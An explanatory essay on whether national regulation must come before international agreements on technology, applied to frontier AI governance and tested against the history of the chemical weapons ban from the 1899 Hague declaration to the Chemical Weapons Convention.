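# Does domestic regulation have to come before international technology agreements?

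## What does it mean to say that domestic regulation must come first?

States govern technology at two levels. Domestic regulation consists of the binding rules that a state (or the European Union, for its members) applies to the people and firms in its jurisdiction. An international regime consists of the treaties, standards, bodies and shared practices through which states govern a matter together. States govern civil aviation, banking, personal data and chemical weapons at both levels. The sequencing claim is that domestic regulation of a technology must come before an international agreement on it.

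Whether domestic regulation must come first is a practical question for people who work on AI policy. On 22 September 2026, leaders and ministers from 21 countries, together with the European Commission, called for tighter control of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The journalist Stanciuc reported in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026) that they want mandatory testing before a model's release, common standards across governments, and perhaps a new international body to set standards and verify compliance. They asked for all of this at once. The US, China, the UK, France, Japan and India did not sign. If domestic regulation must come first, the new body is premature until enough countries have made testing compulsory at home. If not, governments that wait for each other's legislatures are delaying for no benefit.

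### How a treaty reaches a firm

A treaty is a written agreement between states that binds them under international law, whatever its title. The United Nations Treaty Collection's *Treaty Reference Guide* has entries for nine kinds of instrument, including conventions, charters, protocols, declarations and memoranda of understanding. Most declarations are not binding, but a few are, depending on whether the states intended to bind themselves.

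The website Environmental Law Australia describes the typical path of a treaty. Delegations negotiate and agree on a text, and their governments sign it. Signing usually signals only support. A state that has signed makes a legal commitment by ratifying the treaty, that is, by consenting to be bound by it. Its government does this by depositing a formal document with the treaty's secretariat. The treaty binds the states that have ratified it from the date it enters into force, often when enough states have ratified it to meet a threshold in the text. The parties then meet at intervals to report on what they have done.

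Some treaties bind on signature alone, and states can agree to apply a treaty provisionally before it enters into force. A state may also attach a reservation, which limits how the treaty applies to it, but some sponsoring organisations, such as the International Labour Organization, do not allow reservations, according to the legal research journal LLRX (2001).

None of these steps normally binds a company. The parties to a treaty are states, and a state that has promised to make its laboratories test their models still needs implementing law to make them do it. Implementing law is the national law by which a state carries out what a treaty or international standard requires. How much of it a country needs depends partly on its constitution. In Australia and the UK, a treaty generally creates no duties for private firms until parliament legislates. In the Netherlands and the US, courts can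 apply some treaty provisions directly. Even there, a court can do little to enforce a promise that "each party shall require testing" until somebody has defined the offence, named the inspector and set the penalty.

In Australia, domestic legislation comes at the end of the treaty process, according to the Rule of Law Education Centre. A minister first gets the foreign minister's permission to negotiate. Once the negotiating countries have settled the wording, the foreign minister, the Attorney-General, any other relevant minister and the Federal Executive Council approve it, and a representative signs. The treaty then goes before both houses of Parliament for 15 to 20 sitting days. Finally, Parliament makes or reforms the law while the government deposits its instrument of ratification.

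The word "first" is ambiguous because a legislature can work from a finished treaty text and pass its law a month before the country ratifies the treaty. If ratification counts as the moment of agreement, domestic regulation came first, even though the treaty caused the law.

Difficulty passing national laws can also hold up international agreements. In the introduction to its treaty handbook, the United Nations recalls a warning by the Secretary-General that many countries cannot participate fully in treaties because they lack expertise and resources, especially where a treaty requires national legislation. This is a reason to help countries write laws, but it does not mean that they must regulate a technology before anyone can negotiate.

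### Agreement without a treaty

States also make many agreements that are not legally binding. These international guidelines, standards and declarations are called soft law. *International Governance*, a chapter of the textbook *AI Safety Atlas* from the French AI safety centre CeSIA, gives several examples for AI. They include the guidelines of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and the Bletchley Declaration, which came out of a 2023 summit in the UK that 28 nations and the EU attended. Much of soft law's appeal is that it needs no ratification or act of parliament.

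A regulator network is a standing group of national agencies that agree on common rules or methods without a treaty. Its members can implement at home only what their own law already allows. This makes the claim that domestic regulation must come first easier to support, because a network of regulators with powers can exist only after someone has given them those powers. AI safety institutes are a harder case for the claim because they have formed a network even though they usually have no power to regulate. They are government bodies that test advanced AI models and study their risks.

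Some treaties also start out nearly as loose as soft law. In a framework convention, states first commit to general aims and add specific duties later through protocols. Villalobos and Maas (2024), in *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, favour a hybrid for AI that combines wide scope with specific obligations on matters where states already converge. States can converge through national laws, but shared technical practice or a common fear might also lead them to converge.

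All this makes it hard to give "an international agreement" a single date. In spring 2023, three founders of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, proposed a body for superintelligence like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) expected a messier "regime complex" of several institutions with different functions. Parts of such a regime could easily predate national law while others follow it.

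### Three claims under one name

The strict version of the sequencing claim is that no international agreement is possible without prior national law. It would be false if even one international rule took effect when no major state had regulated the technology by the time negotiators settled the text.

The strict version has to specify how much prior law it requires. If every party needs a law beforehand, a single country that joined a treaty and legislated afterwards would disprove it. Nothing could disprove it if any rule in any country is enough, because states regulate almost everything a little. The reading worth testing requires binding rules on that particular technology in at least one state that the agreement could not do without. "Agreement" should also exclude statements like the September 2026 call. Signing it obliged nobody to legislate, so counting it would disprove the strict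 version only trivially.

The historical version is only that national law has usually come first, so a single counterexample doesn't refute it. A fair sample of technologies would refute it if the international rule came first about as often as the national one, or more often. It would also weaken the claim if most of the national laws that look early had been written to implement a treaty whose text already existed.

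The strategic version of the claim is advice to put effort into national law first. History is relevant but can't settle whether the advice is right, because that depends on what the next year of work would achieve. The advice is wrong if the same effort would do more for an eventual agreement through diplomacy, or if early national laws would make agreement harder, for example by writing incompatible definitions into statute.

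People switch between these versions, but they don't all imply one another. If the strict version is true, so is the historical one. But the historical version could be true without the strict one, since national law might usually come first merely because one legislature moves faster than fifty governments. The strategic version could be false even if the strict one is true. If some prior law is indispensable but the states that matter already have it, further work might do more good abroad.

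### Who says what about AI

*International Governance through Domestic Law in the Forthcoming UK Frontier AI Bill* (2024), by Caputo, Belfield and colleagues, reports on a meeting of experts that the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative convened while the British government was developing a bill. The paper calls domestic law "a key part of international regulation" because a British law could change what foreign actors do, a "London Effect", and a good law sets an example for other countries. The term is modelled on the Brussels Effect, in which companies follow EU rules everywhere because this is often cheaper than building two versions of a product. The paper also urges Britain to act while there are still relatively few such laws, so that its bill can become the model for others.

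That is a fairly strong strategic argument for one country, but it is not the strict version. It presents national law as a means of regulating internationally, but does not say that agreement has to wait for it. In one respect it even supports the opposite view, because Caputo and colleagues want the bill to rely, where it can, on safety assurances from foreign authorities, with a power to act directly in emergencies. They add that no state can build such a system of mutual assurance alone, so the British law they recommend would work best with an international arrangement that did not yet exist.

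OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, sets out an explicit, mostly domestic sequence that it calls "reverse federalism". California, New York and Illinois developed similar frontier AI laws first, and the blueprint says Congress should now turn their common core into a federal framework that displaces state laws on the same risks. The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation would evaluate the most capable models before release, once it has the staff and expertise, but could not block them. The blueprint also calls on democracies to develop compatible safety frameworks, share information and use the network of AI safety institutes to build common methods. It does not say that this international work must wait for Congress to legislate.

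Local laws can serve as a base for wider agreements only as far as they match, and how well they do is open to dispute. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, agrees that the US states have served as laboratories. It also finds that states and foreign governments still disagree on key definitions and on scope, details that have often held up legislation. The bills that passed were the modest ones, close to what companies already did.

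Other writers stress the limits of national law. CeSIA says individual countries cannot effectively regulate AI alone within their own borders, because no country has a monopoly on development, the harms cross borders, and governments may hold back from strict rules for fear of falling behind. Trager, Harack and Reuel (2023) also call domestic regulation insufficient, and propose international certification of whole jurisdictions against minimum standards. These arguments are mostly compatible with the claim that domestic regulation must come first, since a first step need not be sufficient. Only the fear of falling behind counts against the claim, because it suggests that some governments will not pass laws until there is an international agreement.

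Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, describes an international agency that could harmonise domestic regimes (make their rules the same or compatible) and monitor them. The agency could not do this work until those regimes existed, but states could found it first and then write their laws to its template.

Some people hold the opposite of the sequencing claim. In *AI Regulation and the China Question*, the legal scholar Sunstein (2026) reports that "many intelligent people" think the US should not regulate AI without some kind of agreement with China. He disagrees, arguing that nobody would suspend American fraud law until China had a matching one, and that much AI regulation would likewise prevent harm at home. He adds that domestic regulation may spur international action, though he admits that this point needs a longer defence. In a comment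 on the essay, a reader, Matt Reardon, objected that the current debate is about a narrower class of rules, those strong enough to guard against existential risk, and that these directly affect the race. The objection is fair. Sunstein's examples show that some domestic regulation can go ahead alone, but they may be least relevant to the rules that most need a treaty.

Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, takes a looser view. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) lists three steps: outside evaluators inside each company, coordination within and among democracies, and coordination with authoritarian governments. He writes that the steps "do not need to be taken strictly in order". Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he outlined principles for frontier AI legislation while still urging the US to pursue coordination with China. Anton Leicht, who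 writes the newsletter *Threading the Needle*, doubts that the conditions for preventative international governance will ever all hold at once.

None of these people asserts the strict version, though someone else may well hold it. Oxford and OpenAI say only that national law helps. Why it might help or hinder international agreements is a separate question about causes.

### Four dates and a cause

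To check the claim against history one needs dates, and a careless choice of dates can settle the answer in advance. For any technology, four events are worth dating:

1. The first national law in a major state, meaning one whose firms, market or arsenal are so large that an agreement without it would achieve little. The law must bind. Voluntary pledges by companies do not count, and neither does a testing institute without powers.
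2. The first international principle, when several states declare together how they think the technology ought to be governed, with no machinery behind the words.
3. The first operative international rule. For a treaty this is entry into force. For soft law or a network's standard, it is the point at which national authorities start to apply it.
4. The spread of national law elsewhere, which is usually a run of years.

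Principles and operative rules need separate dates because decades can pass between them, and a principle that nobody applied is weak evidence that international agreement led the way. The first national law also needs to be dated separately from later ones, as an invented case shows. Suppose one large country bans a chemical in 1950, a conference condemns it in 1955, a treaty enters into force in 1965, and forty more countries pass bans between 1964 and 1975. The large country's ban came fifteen years before the treaty took effect, but the other forty countries passed their bans after the treaty text was written. Whether domestic regulation came first therefore depends on which country's law is being compared with the treaty.

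Dates alone cannot establish causation. A war or a disaster may prompt the national law and the treaty separately, or a legislature may act early because it expects a treaty. Good evidence that national law drove an agreement would be treaty language that follows a statute, or a government that regulated its own firms and then pressed other states to match it. Evidence for the opposite direction would be acts that name the treaty they carry out, or near-identical laws passed within a few years of each other in countries that barely have the industry. The underlying question is whether the later event would have happened without the earlier one, and historians can usually answer it only with more or less confidence.

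The choice of cases can also mislead. When Microsoft looked for international analogies for AI governance, it studied the bodies that deal with civil aviation, nuclear power and global capital flows, all of which exist and function. Studying them is a sensible way to learn how institutions work but a poor way to learn whether domestic regulation leads to agreement, because it leaves out every technology that countries regulated at home and never managed to agree on.

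## Why might national law have to come first, and why might it not?

The simplest reason to expect national law first is that a government can promise abroad only what its legislature will accept. Putnam (1988), in *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, described international bargaining as a two-level game. A leader negotiates with foreign counterparts at one table, and at a second table with the legislators, ministries, unions and industries whose consent the deal needs. Putnam calls the set of all deals that would win a straight yes-or-no vote at home the country's win-set. Two countries can agree only on a deal that lies in both win-sets, so agreement becomes likelier as the win-sets grow. (He uses "ratification" for any decision at home that a deal needs in order to take effect, which is wider than its meaning in treaty law.)

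A deal can collapse even when the leader who made it was sincere, which Putnam calls involuntary defection. In the Kennedy Round of trade talks in the 1960s, American negotiators agreed to abolish the American Selling Price, a method of valuing certain imports that raised the duty on them, but Congress did not approve the change. Partners who have seen this happen grow wary of the next American promise. A law already in force removes that doubt. If Congress had already required AI laboratories to test their models, a foreign government would not have to guess whether Congress would pass such a requirement.

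This argument is sound, but it does not show that domestic law must come first. It requires a legislature willing to approve an agreement, and an existing statute is only one way to show that willingness. After the American Selling Price fiasco, Congress used the Trade Act of 1974 to guarantee an up-or-down vote on completed agreements and set up committees to keep negotiators in touch with the affected industries. This gave foreign governments some assurance while leaving the trade rules to be settled in the negotiations.

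An early law can even shrink the win-set. In an example of Putnam's, 45 percent of voters rank option A first, no agreement second and option B last. Another 45 percent rank B first, no agreement second and A last. The other 10 percent prefer B, then A, then no agreement. Either option beats no agreement by 55 to 45, so the negotiator could get either one ratified. We can extend the example by supposing that parliament enacted B as national law before the talks began. If voters care mainly about which rule applies at home, they will now compare A with B instead of with having no rule. A will lose by 55 to 45, so the negotiator can get only B ratified.

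Some governments would welcome a national law that limits what their negotiators can concede. The economist Thomas Schelling, whom Putnam quotes, pointed out that a negotiator with little freedom to concede can often hold out for better terms. But if both sides limit their negotiators this way, their win-sets (the agreements each could get approved at home) may no longer overlap, which would make a deal impossible.

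### Firms and officials who already live with a rule

National law can also give firms a reason to want an international agreement. A firm that has to meet a costly rule at home competes with foreign firms that don't. It might prefer to have no rule, but if it must follow one, it would like its rivals to follow it too. Elizabeth DeSombre tested this idea in *Domestic Sources of International Environmental Policy* (2000), using American rules on endangered species, air pollution and ocean fishing. According to Stevis's detailed review, she found that the US typically tried to spread a rule abroad when both environmentalists and the regulated industry stood to gain. Neither group managed to launch an attempt without the other in any of the cases. She calls these allies Baptists and bootleggers, after the preachers and smugglers who both had reason to like bans on alcohol.

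Getting other countries to adopt the rule was harder. The best predictor of success was a credible threat of trade sanctions in a market that the US dominated. A rule's international legitimacy seemed to make no difference. DeSombre's study shows that a national statute can cause an international rule, but through pressure at least as much as consent, and all her evidence comes from one very powerful country. Stevis doubts that weaker states have the same experience, since they may mostly be adjusting to other countries' rules. A small country that regulates first has an aggrieved industry but lacks the leverage to make other countries adopt its rule.

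Countries with experienced institutions may also get to shape the international text. In *Standards for global markets*, Büthe and Mattli (2010) studied the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), private bodies that together produce about 80 percent of international product standards. In 2001 and 2002 they surveyed standards managers in the US, Germany, Spain, Sweden and the UK, and received 1,385 responses. Most respondents said that early involvement was important to changing a draft. By the last stage when firms could still influence the draft, 83 percent of European firms typically knew that a new standard was coming, compared with fewer than 70 percent of American firms.

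Büthe and Mattli explain the gap by how countries organise standard-setting at home. A European country usually has a single national standards body, structured much like the international ones, which passes news to firms and settles on one position. The US has hundreds of competing bodies that treat such news as a commercial asset. In finance, however, American interests tend to prevail because American institutions fit the international accounting body better, according to *The Privatization of Regulation in the World Economy* (The Regulatory Review, 2011), the two scholars' summary of their book *New Global Rulers*.

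These findings are a good argument for building capable institutions early, but a weaker one for passing laws early, because the standards are voluntary and private organisations write them. A national body with technical experts but no statutory powers might have as much influence on a draft as a regulator would.

### Large markets that export their rules

National law can also spread without negotiation. In a 1995 book, the political scientist David Vogel called one version of this the California effect. Mitchell's *Trading Up*, a review of that book, defines it as high standards in one country causing its trading partners to raise theirs. The Brussels Effect extends the idea to the EU. Bradford (2012), in *The Brussels Effect*, argued that the EU can export its rules without international institutions or other nations' cooperation.

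It works only under certain conditions, and Bradford (2021), in *The European Union in a globalised world*, lists five:

1. The jurisdiction has a large consumer market that foreign firms cannot afford to leave.
2. It has regulators with the expertise and powers to enforce its rules.
3. Its politicians want strict rules.
4. The rules apply to something that cannot easily move away. Consumers stay put, while capital can leave.
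5. Firms find it impractical or too expensive to make one version of a product for the strict market and another for everyone else.

The evidence for this kind of spread is decent for traded goods. *Does the 'California effect' operate across borders?* found that developing countries that export cars and car parts to places with strict emission standards tend to have stricter standards themselves. Fredriksson and Millimet (2002), in *Is there a 'California effect' in US environmental policymaking?*, looked at the overall cost of pollution control in US states from 1977 to 1994 and found at best a minor role for California. The two results are compatible, because a car maker has to meet the standards of the place where it sells the car, while a factory elsewhere can sell to California without meeting California's rules on smoke.

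Writers also disagree about how voluntary the process is. Bradford says market forces alone are enough to spread EU rules, so the EU need not coerce anyone. ITIF's *How the Brussels Effect Hinders Innovation in the Global South* (2026) sides with critics who call market-access conditions coercive and object that countries adopt the rules without involving the people affected.

The Brussels Effect is awkward for the claim that national law must come first, because when it works fully, nobody needs a treaty. Bradford expects the EU to seek treaties mainly where the effect fails, for instance when European exporters face looser rules in important foreign markets, or when the EU lacks the capacity to regulate a matter itself. In the first case, national law does come before the treaty, but the EU seeks the treaty because that law was not enough. In the second, weak regulation at home is itself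 a reason to negotiate.

Daniel Drezner is less confident that the strictest regulator's rules prevail. In a 2007 essay for Cato Unbound that summarises his book *All Politics Is Global*, he agrees that governments with large markets write the rules, but argues that global rules are effective if and only if those governments agree with each other. He counted only the US and the EU at the time, and China would have to be added today. On his account, the outcome depends on whether the largest markets want similar rules and how much it would cost them to change their existing ones. A national law helps if it brings a large market's rules closer to those of the others, and can do harm if it moves them further away.

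### Two states that wait for each other

The best-known argument for reaching an international agreement first is the "race to the bottom." On this account, firms move to wherever the rules are cheapest to follow, governments loosen their rules for fear of losing investment and tax revenue, and standards fall everywhere. Even a government that wants strict rules will therefore not adopt them alone.

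A small example shows when the fear should stop a state from acting. Two states each choose whether to regulate a technology. In each cell, the first number is what State A gets and the second is what State B gets.

| | B regulates | B does not regulate |
|---|---|---|
| **A regulates** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A does not regulate** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If country B regulates, country A gets 3 by regulating and 4 by not regulating. If B does not regulate, A gets 0 by regulating and 1 by not regulating. A is better off by 1 not regulating in either case, and the same is true for B. So neither regulates, and each gets 1 when both could have had 3. A treaty would be worth 2 to each of them if it could be enforced, since each could still gain 1 by breaking it. In this case, national law can come first only if a government misjudges its own interests.

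Now suppose that regulating also brings a state a benefit *b* at home, whatever the other state does. Fraud law, Sunstein's example, brings such a benefit. If the other state regulates, a state gets 3 + *b* by regulating and 4 by not regulating. If the other state doesn't regulate, the payoffs are *b* and 1. When *b* is greater than 1, regulating is better in both cases, so both states regulate and get 3 + *b*, and a treaty adds nothing. When *b* is less than 1, neither regulates alone, and a treaty would raise each state's payoff from 1 to 3 + *b*.

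National law therefore comes first most easily where states least need a treaty. This makes the historical record harder to interpret, because a technology that many countries regulated early may simply have a large *b*, and their later success in agreeing on it is weak evidence about technologies with a small *b*. It also explains why Sunstein and his critic could argue about China without addressing the same kind of case, since fraud law has a large *b* and strict limits on frontier AI might not.

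States need not have the same *b*. Let it be 2 for A and 0.5 for B. A regulates alone and gets 2, while B holds back and gets 4. If B then joined, A would get 5 and B would get 3.5. A would gain 3 from B's law, so it has every reason to press for it, but B would lose 0.5 and will refuse unless A offers a payment or makes a threat worth more than that. This is roughly the position DeSombre described, in which a state that already regulates wants company and gets it only if it has leverage. Had B believed that A would regulate only under a treaty, B would have gladly signed, since 3.5 is better than 1. By legislating first, A gave that away. (B might well have guessed that A would regulate anyway.)

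Among other simplifications, the example gives the states equal markets and has them choose only once. A state with a large market can make its rival's exporters follow its rules, which reduces what the rival gains by not regulating. Putnam also notes that players who expect to meet again are much less tempted to cheat, and this holds in the example. Suppose that *b* is zero and each state regulates until the other stops, then never regulates again. A state that cheats gets 4 once and 1 in every later round, whereas it would get 3 in every round if both kept regulating. Both will keep regulating if each values the next round at least a third as much as the present one. They could then manage without a treaty, as long as each can see what the other is doing.

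Most importantly, the example assumes that governments know *b*, but with a new technology they may have little idea what it is. A government that thinks the risk is small will see no reason to regulate alone, though an accident could quickly change its mind. Two governments can also look at the same evidence and disagree about whether *b* is above or below 1.

States race to the bottom less often than people tend to assume. *Dynamics of Regulatory Change*, the introduction to a collection of essays prompted by Vogel's book, reports that virtually all scholars who have examined the claim that they do dispute it. According to the essays, national rules continued to differ, with some movement towards stricter ones. Bradford offers the Brussels Effect as one explanation. But this evidence is mostly about consumer and environmental rules, where the regulator can usually stop a product at the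 border. An EU ban on selling an unsafe AI model would reach any company that wants European customers, while an EU rule on what laboratories may train or use internally would reach only laboratories within its jurisdiction. The fear of regulating alone is more reasonable for the second kind of rule.

### Agreements that make national law easier

International agreement can also help a government adopt a stalled national measure. Putnam's main example is the 1978 summit of Western leaders in Bonn. West Germany promised a fiscal stimulus worth 1 percent of its national product, and Japan promised new efforts to reach 7 percent growth. President Carter, whose energy programme was stuck in Congress, promised to lift price controls on American oil by the end of 1980. In each government, a powerful minority already favoured what the other governments were asking for but could not get it adopted.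 American officials occasionally invited their counterparts to press the US harder to cut oil imports. Putnam concludes that without the summit, the governments would very probably not have made these changes as soon or on the same scale.

Two mechanisms were at work. In the first, which Putnam calls synergistic linkage, an international deal can offer voters something that no domestic bargain could, such as export jobs that depend on growth abroad, and some of them will accept an unwelcome measure in return. In the second, reverberation, messages from abroad can change minds at home. A minister who wants to regulate AI could use a treaty for both, by pointing to what other countries will do in exchange and by citing their judgement that the risk is real.

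Bonn is good evidence that an international agreement can come before national policy, but it is an imperfect comparison because the leaders signed no treaty, the subject was economic policy, and Carter lifted the controls by administrative decision, without a new law. Foreign pressure also worked only because it reinforced people inside the government who already wanted the policy. A treaty on a technology that no ministry wanted to regulate would lack that internal support.

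Standing international bodies can reverse the order more routinely. According to Büthe and Mattli, countries still wrote the vast majority of new product standards for their own markets in the mid-1980s. By 2010, international committees were writing most of them and countries were adopting the results, sometimes with slight changes. World Trade Organization rules encouraged this by requiring members to base regulations that affect market access on international standards whenever possible. Domestic institutions came first in one sense, since national bodies founded the IEC in 1906 and ISO in 1947. But the international standard for a new product now often exists before any national rule about it.

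The remaining argument for agreeing early is that national rules become harder to change over time. When fire destroyed much of central Baltimore in the early twentieth century, fire companies came from as far away as New York and found that their hoses did not fit the city's hydrants, because each town had chosen a connector that suited it. Electrical plugs still differ between countries because a common design would take hundreds of millions of adapters and, in many countries, the eventual replacement of every socket. Each new building raised the cost of changing, even though no country had chosen its plug to block an agreement.

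Laws similarly become harder to change as people invest in complying with them. Drezner's example is genetically modified crops. The US and the EU adopted different rules, and farmers, biotechnology firms and consumer groups on each side had strong reasons to defend their own. Each government promoted its rules in friendly international forums, but neither persuaded the other to change, and the rest of the world split between them. Bradford argues that where her five conditions are met, the stricter rule wins and no such rivalry arises. Both could be right if farmers can grow one crop for Europe and another for everyone else, because her fifth condition would then not be met.

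Hardening is most dangerous when several large markets legislate separately at about the same time. A single early law does less harm and may give other governments something to copy. Governments therefore have reason to agree on definitions and test methods before each writes its own, and they could do this long before they are ready for a treaty.

### The same arguments about AI

The fear of moving alone now dominates the debate about AI, and many people conclude from it that a country should put off safety rules, win the technological race, and set the rules later from a position of strength. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, calls this position the Regulation Sacrifice. He finds it in US Vice President Vance's warnings to European allies and in the submissions that AI companies made to the US government in March 2025. OpenAI wrote of "a Chinese Communist Party determined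 to overtake us by 2030", and Google called AI development a "global competition". (By June 2026 OpenAI was asking Congress for a federal framework.) On this view neither national law nor international agreement comes first. Abiri argues that the same thinking also reduces international initiatives to toothless statements of principle, so the race argument can block treaties as well as national laws.

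Abiri disputes the assumptions behind it, two of which correspond to numbers in the two-state example. The first is that a country that holds back from regulating wins a lasting lead, which is why the 4 is so high. He argues that AI capabilities spread too fast for that, citing a fall in the performance gap between American and Chinese systems from 9 percent to 2 percent in thirteen months. If he is right and the 4 drops below 3, each state would want to regulate as long as it expected the other to do so. The two states would still need to reassure each other, but they would not need to punish cheats, so a fairly loose agreement might be enough.

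The second assumption is that rules slow a country's own developers, which is why the lone regulator gets 0. Abiri's evidence against this is weaker. He cites a pilot of a risk framework from the US standards agency NIST, in which 67 percent of participants said it streamlined their work, and a study that found a 15 percent rise in funding for financial technology firms in a "regulatory sandbox", a scheme in which firms try out products under supervision. The NIST framework is voluntary and a sandbox is fairly light oversight, so neither is much evidence of how developers would be affected by a compulsory test that could delay a model's release by months. Advocates of strict national rules still have to show that the delay would be small or that the benefit at home would outweigh it.

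Lancieri (2025), in *AI regulation*, describes a choice between arbitrage, in which companies exploit whichever country has the loosest rules, and fragmentation, in which they face different rules in each country. Arbitrage is a risk when one country legislates alone, and fragmentation is a risk when many legislate separately. He expects governments to respond by harmonising their rules in clubs of countries with similar interests, although high stakes and conflicting interests will push them back towards isolation. The 21 countries that called for mandatory testing in September 2026 could form such a club with the EU. Without the US and China, though, it would lack two of the three largest markets, and on Drezner's account its rules could not become effective global rules.

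## Did the ban on chemical weapons lead or follow national law?

In 1899, governments promised not to fire gas shells, before any army had used them in a major war. Most had no law restricting what chemical companies could make or sell for weapons until the 1990s. This order appears to contradict the claim that domestic regulation has to come first, but the ban on chemical weapons combines two tasks. A government has to give up its own weapons, which it can mostly do by giving orders to its army. It also has to stop private firms from supplying weapons to anyone else, which requires law.

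### Promises between armies

In the Hague declaration of 29 July 1899, which the US never joined, states agreed not to use projectiles whose sole purpose was to spread asphyxiating or harmful gases. *Declaration (IV,2) concerning Asphyxiating Gases*, the text published by the International Committee of the Red Cross, limits the promise to wars between the parties and ends it once a non-party joins the war. The declaration took effect on 4 September 1900, according to *Declaration concerning the prohibition of the use of projectiles*, an entry in the Dutch government's treaty database.

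No major state seems to have had a law on gas shells when the Hague declaration banned them in 1899. The best-known earlier national rule was an 1863 order to the Union army that banned poison in warfare, but the United States was the one great power that did not join the declaration. The declaration failed in the First World War. Germany released chlorine from cylinders at Ypres in 1915, which a rule about projectiles did not clearly cover, and both sides later fired the gas shells that the declaration prohibited.

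The Geneva Protocol of 1925 prohibits the use in war of poisonous gases and bacteriological weapons. States signed it on 17 June 1925 and it entered into force on 8 February 1928, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Geneva Protocol* (1925). All the great powers except the US and Japan ratified it before the Second World War, but Britain, France and the Soviet Union attached reservations. France declared that the Protocol bound it only towards other parties, and would cease to bind it towards any enemy that violated it or whose allies did. NTI, a Washington non-profit that works on weapons of mass destruction, concludes that such reservations generally reduced the Protocol to a ban on first use among its parties. The Protocol allowed states to keep the stockpiles they would need to retaliate with gas, and it did not provide for inspections. Most parties have since withdrawn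 their reservations, according to The Trench's *The 1925 Geneva Protocol* (2026).

The US took almost fifty years to ratify the Geneva Protocol, for reasons that had little to do with domestic regulation. In 1922 it proposed a treaty on submarines and poison gas, which the Senate approved without a dissenting vote, according to *Primary Documents*, an online collection on the First World War. That treaty never took effect because France objected to its submarine rules. In 1926 the Senate dropped the Geneva Protocol after the army's Chemical Warfare Service, veterans' groups and the chemical industry campaigned against it. No statute on gas explains the change. In Putnam's terms, only the 1922 treaty was inside the Senate's win-set, the range of agreements it would approve.

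President Nixon resubmitted the Geneva Protocol to the Senate in August 1970. According to FAS, his Secretary of State recommended reserving the right to retaliate and held that the Protocol did not cover tear gas or herbicides, both of which American forces had used in Vietnam. The Senate consented in December 1974, and the US ratified the Protocol on 22 January 1975.

### Export licences, old stocks and the chemical industry

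National rules on firms came later, in response to a treaty violation. In early 1984 a United Nations team found that Iraq had used chemical weapons against Iran. Iraq had bought at least some of the precursors, the chemicals used to make them, through ordinary trade. From April 1984 several governments required exporters to get a licence before selling certain precursors abroad.

The licensing rules differed from country to country, and some buyers tried to get around them. According to the Australia Group's *Background Paper*, Australia proposed in April 1985 that the countries with licensing rules meet to harmonise them, and 15 of them met in Brussels that June with the European Commission. They became known as the Australia Group, which now has 42 member countries and the EU, according to its *History*. It works much like a regulator network, and each member applies the agreed controls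 through its own law. Officials refuse an export only if they have a particular concern that the buyer will divert it to weapons, so a licence requirement is not a ban. Since 1986 members have also pressed other supplier countries to adopt similar rules.

This is the best evidence in the chemical weapons case for the claim that domestic regulation has to come first. Countries adopted national rules and then harmonised them, and all the group's members at the time then signed the Chemical Weapons Convention as soon as it opened for signature. But the *Background Paper* attributes the first licences to both the "clear and unequivocal violation" of the Geneva Protocol and the evidence about Iraq's suppliers. So an international principle, though weak, helped produce the national law. The group also admits that it cannot establish definitively how effective its controls have been.

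Three other events before the Convention made agreement easier, but none imposed a binding rule on companies. In 1985 Congress ordered the US army to destroy its existing stockpile of lethal chemical weapons. The order was part of a bargain that let the army buy new binary weapons, in which two less dangerous ingredients mix in flight, so Congress was modernising the arsenal more than disarming. Still, the US had already decided to destroy most of the weapons that the Convention would later require it to give up.

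At a conference Australia hosted in Canberra in September 1989, chemical industry representatives told officials from more than 60 countries that they supported a treaty. This was a considerable change from 1926, when the industry had helped to block the Geneva Protocol in the US Senate. In June 1990 Presidents Bush and Gorbachev signed an agreement to stop producing chemical weapons and to cut each side's stocks to 5,000 tonnes. The agreement never entered into force, but negotiators allowed for such deals in the Convention, which requires its inspectorate to consider ways to avoid duplicating checks where two states already verify each other's destruction of weapons.

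### What the Convention requires

The Convention opened for signature in Paris in January 1993 and entered into force on 29 April 1997. Parties must destroy the chemical weapons they hold, and the treaty created the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), based in The Hague, to check that they do. Under the OPCW's *Chemical Weapons Convention*, each party also promises "never under any circumstances" to develop, produce, stockpile, transfer or use chemical weapons, or to help anyone else do so. This rules out the retaliation that reservations to the Geneva Protocol had allowed.

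The original deadline for destruction was ten years after entry into force. By August 2025 parties had destroyed all 72,304 tons they had declared, according to UNIDIR (2026), the United Nations' disarmament research institute. The US was the last to finish, in July 2023, sixteen years late.

Under the Convention, any toxic chemical or precursor counts as a weapon unless it is intended for a permitted purpose and held in types and quantities that fit that purpose. Chlorine is therefore legal at a waterworks but not in a shell. The definition also covers toxic chemicals that have not been invented yet.

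Inspectors cannot watch every chemical, so they check those on three lists, called schedules. Schedule 1 contains warfare agents, such as sarin and mustard gas, and a few close precursors. A country may hold at most one tonne of these, under strict supervision, for purposes such as medical research or testing protective equipment. The other two schedules mostly concern ordinary industry.

| | Schedule 2 | Schedule 3 |
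|---|---|---|
| Examples | thiodiglycol, arsenic trichloride | phosgene, hydrogen cyanide |
| State must declare a site above | 1 kg, 100 kg or 1 tonne a year, depending on the chemical | 30 tonnes a year |
| Routine inspections possible above | 10 kg, 1 tonne or 10 tonnes a year | 200 tonnes a year |
| Minimum notice before inspectors arrive | 48 hours | 120 hours |
| Normal maximum length | 96 hours | 24 hours |

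Any party can also demand a challenge inspection of any place in another party's territory, declared or not. The inspected state gets at least 12 hours' notice before the team reaches its border. It may shield sensitive equipment unrelated to the treaty, but it must let the inspectors in. The OPCW's Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three quarters of its 41 members vote within 12 hours that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty.

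Article VII requires each party to prohibit people and companies on its territory from doing anything the state itself has promised not to do, and to back this with criminal penalties that also cover its citizens abroad. Each party must also set up a National Authority to deal with the OPCW. The article sets no deadline for the legislation, but Article VI requires a state to make its first declaration about industry within 30 days of the treaty taking effect for it. Few governments could collect that information without a law, so in practice most states had to legislate before the treaty bound them if they wanted to comply from the start.

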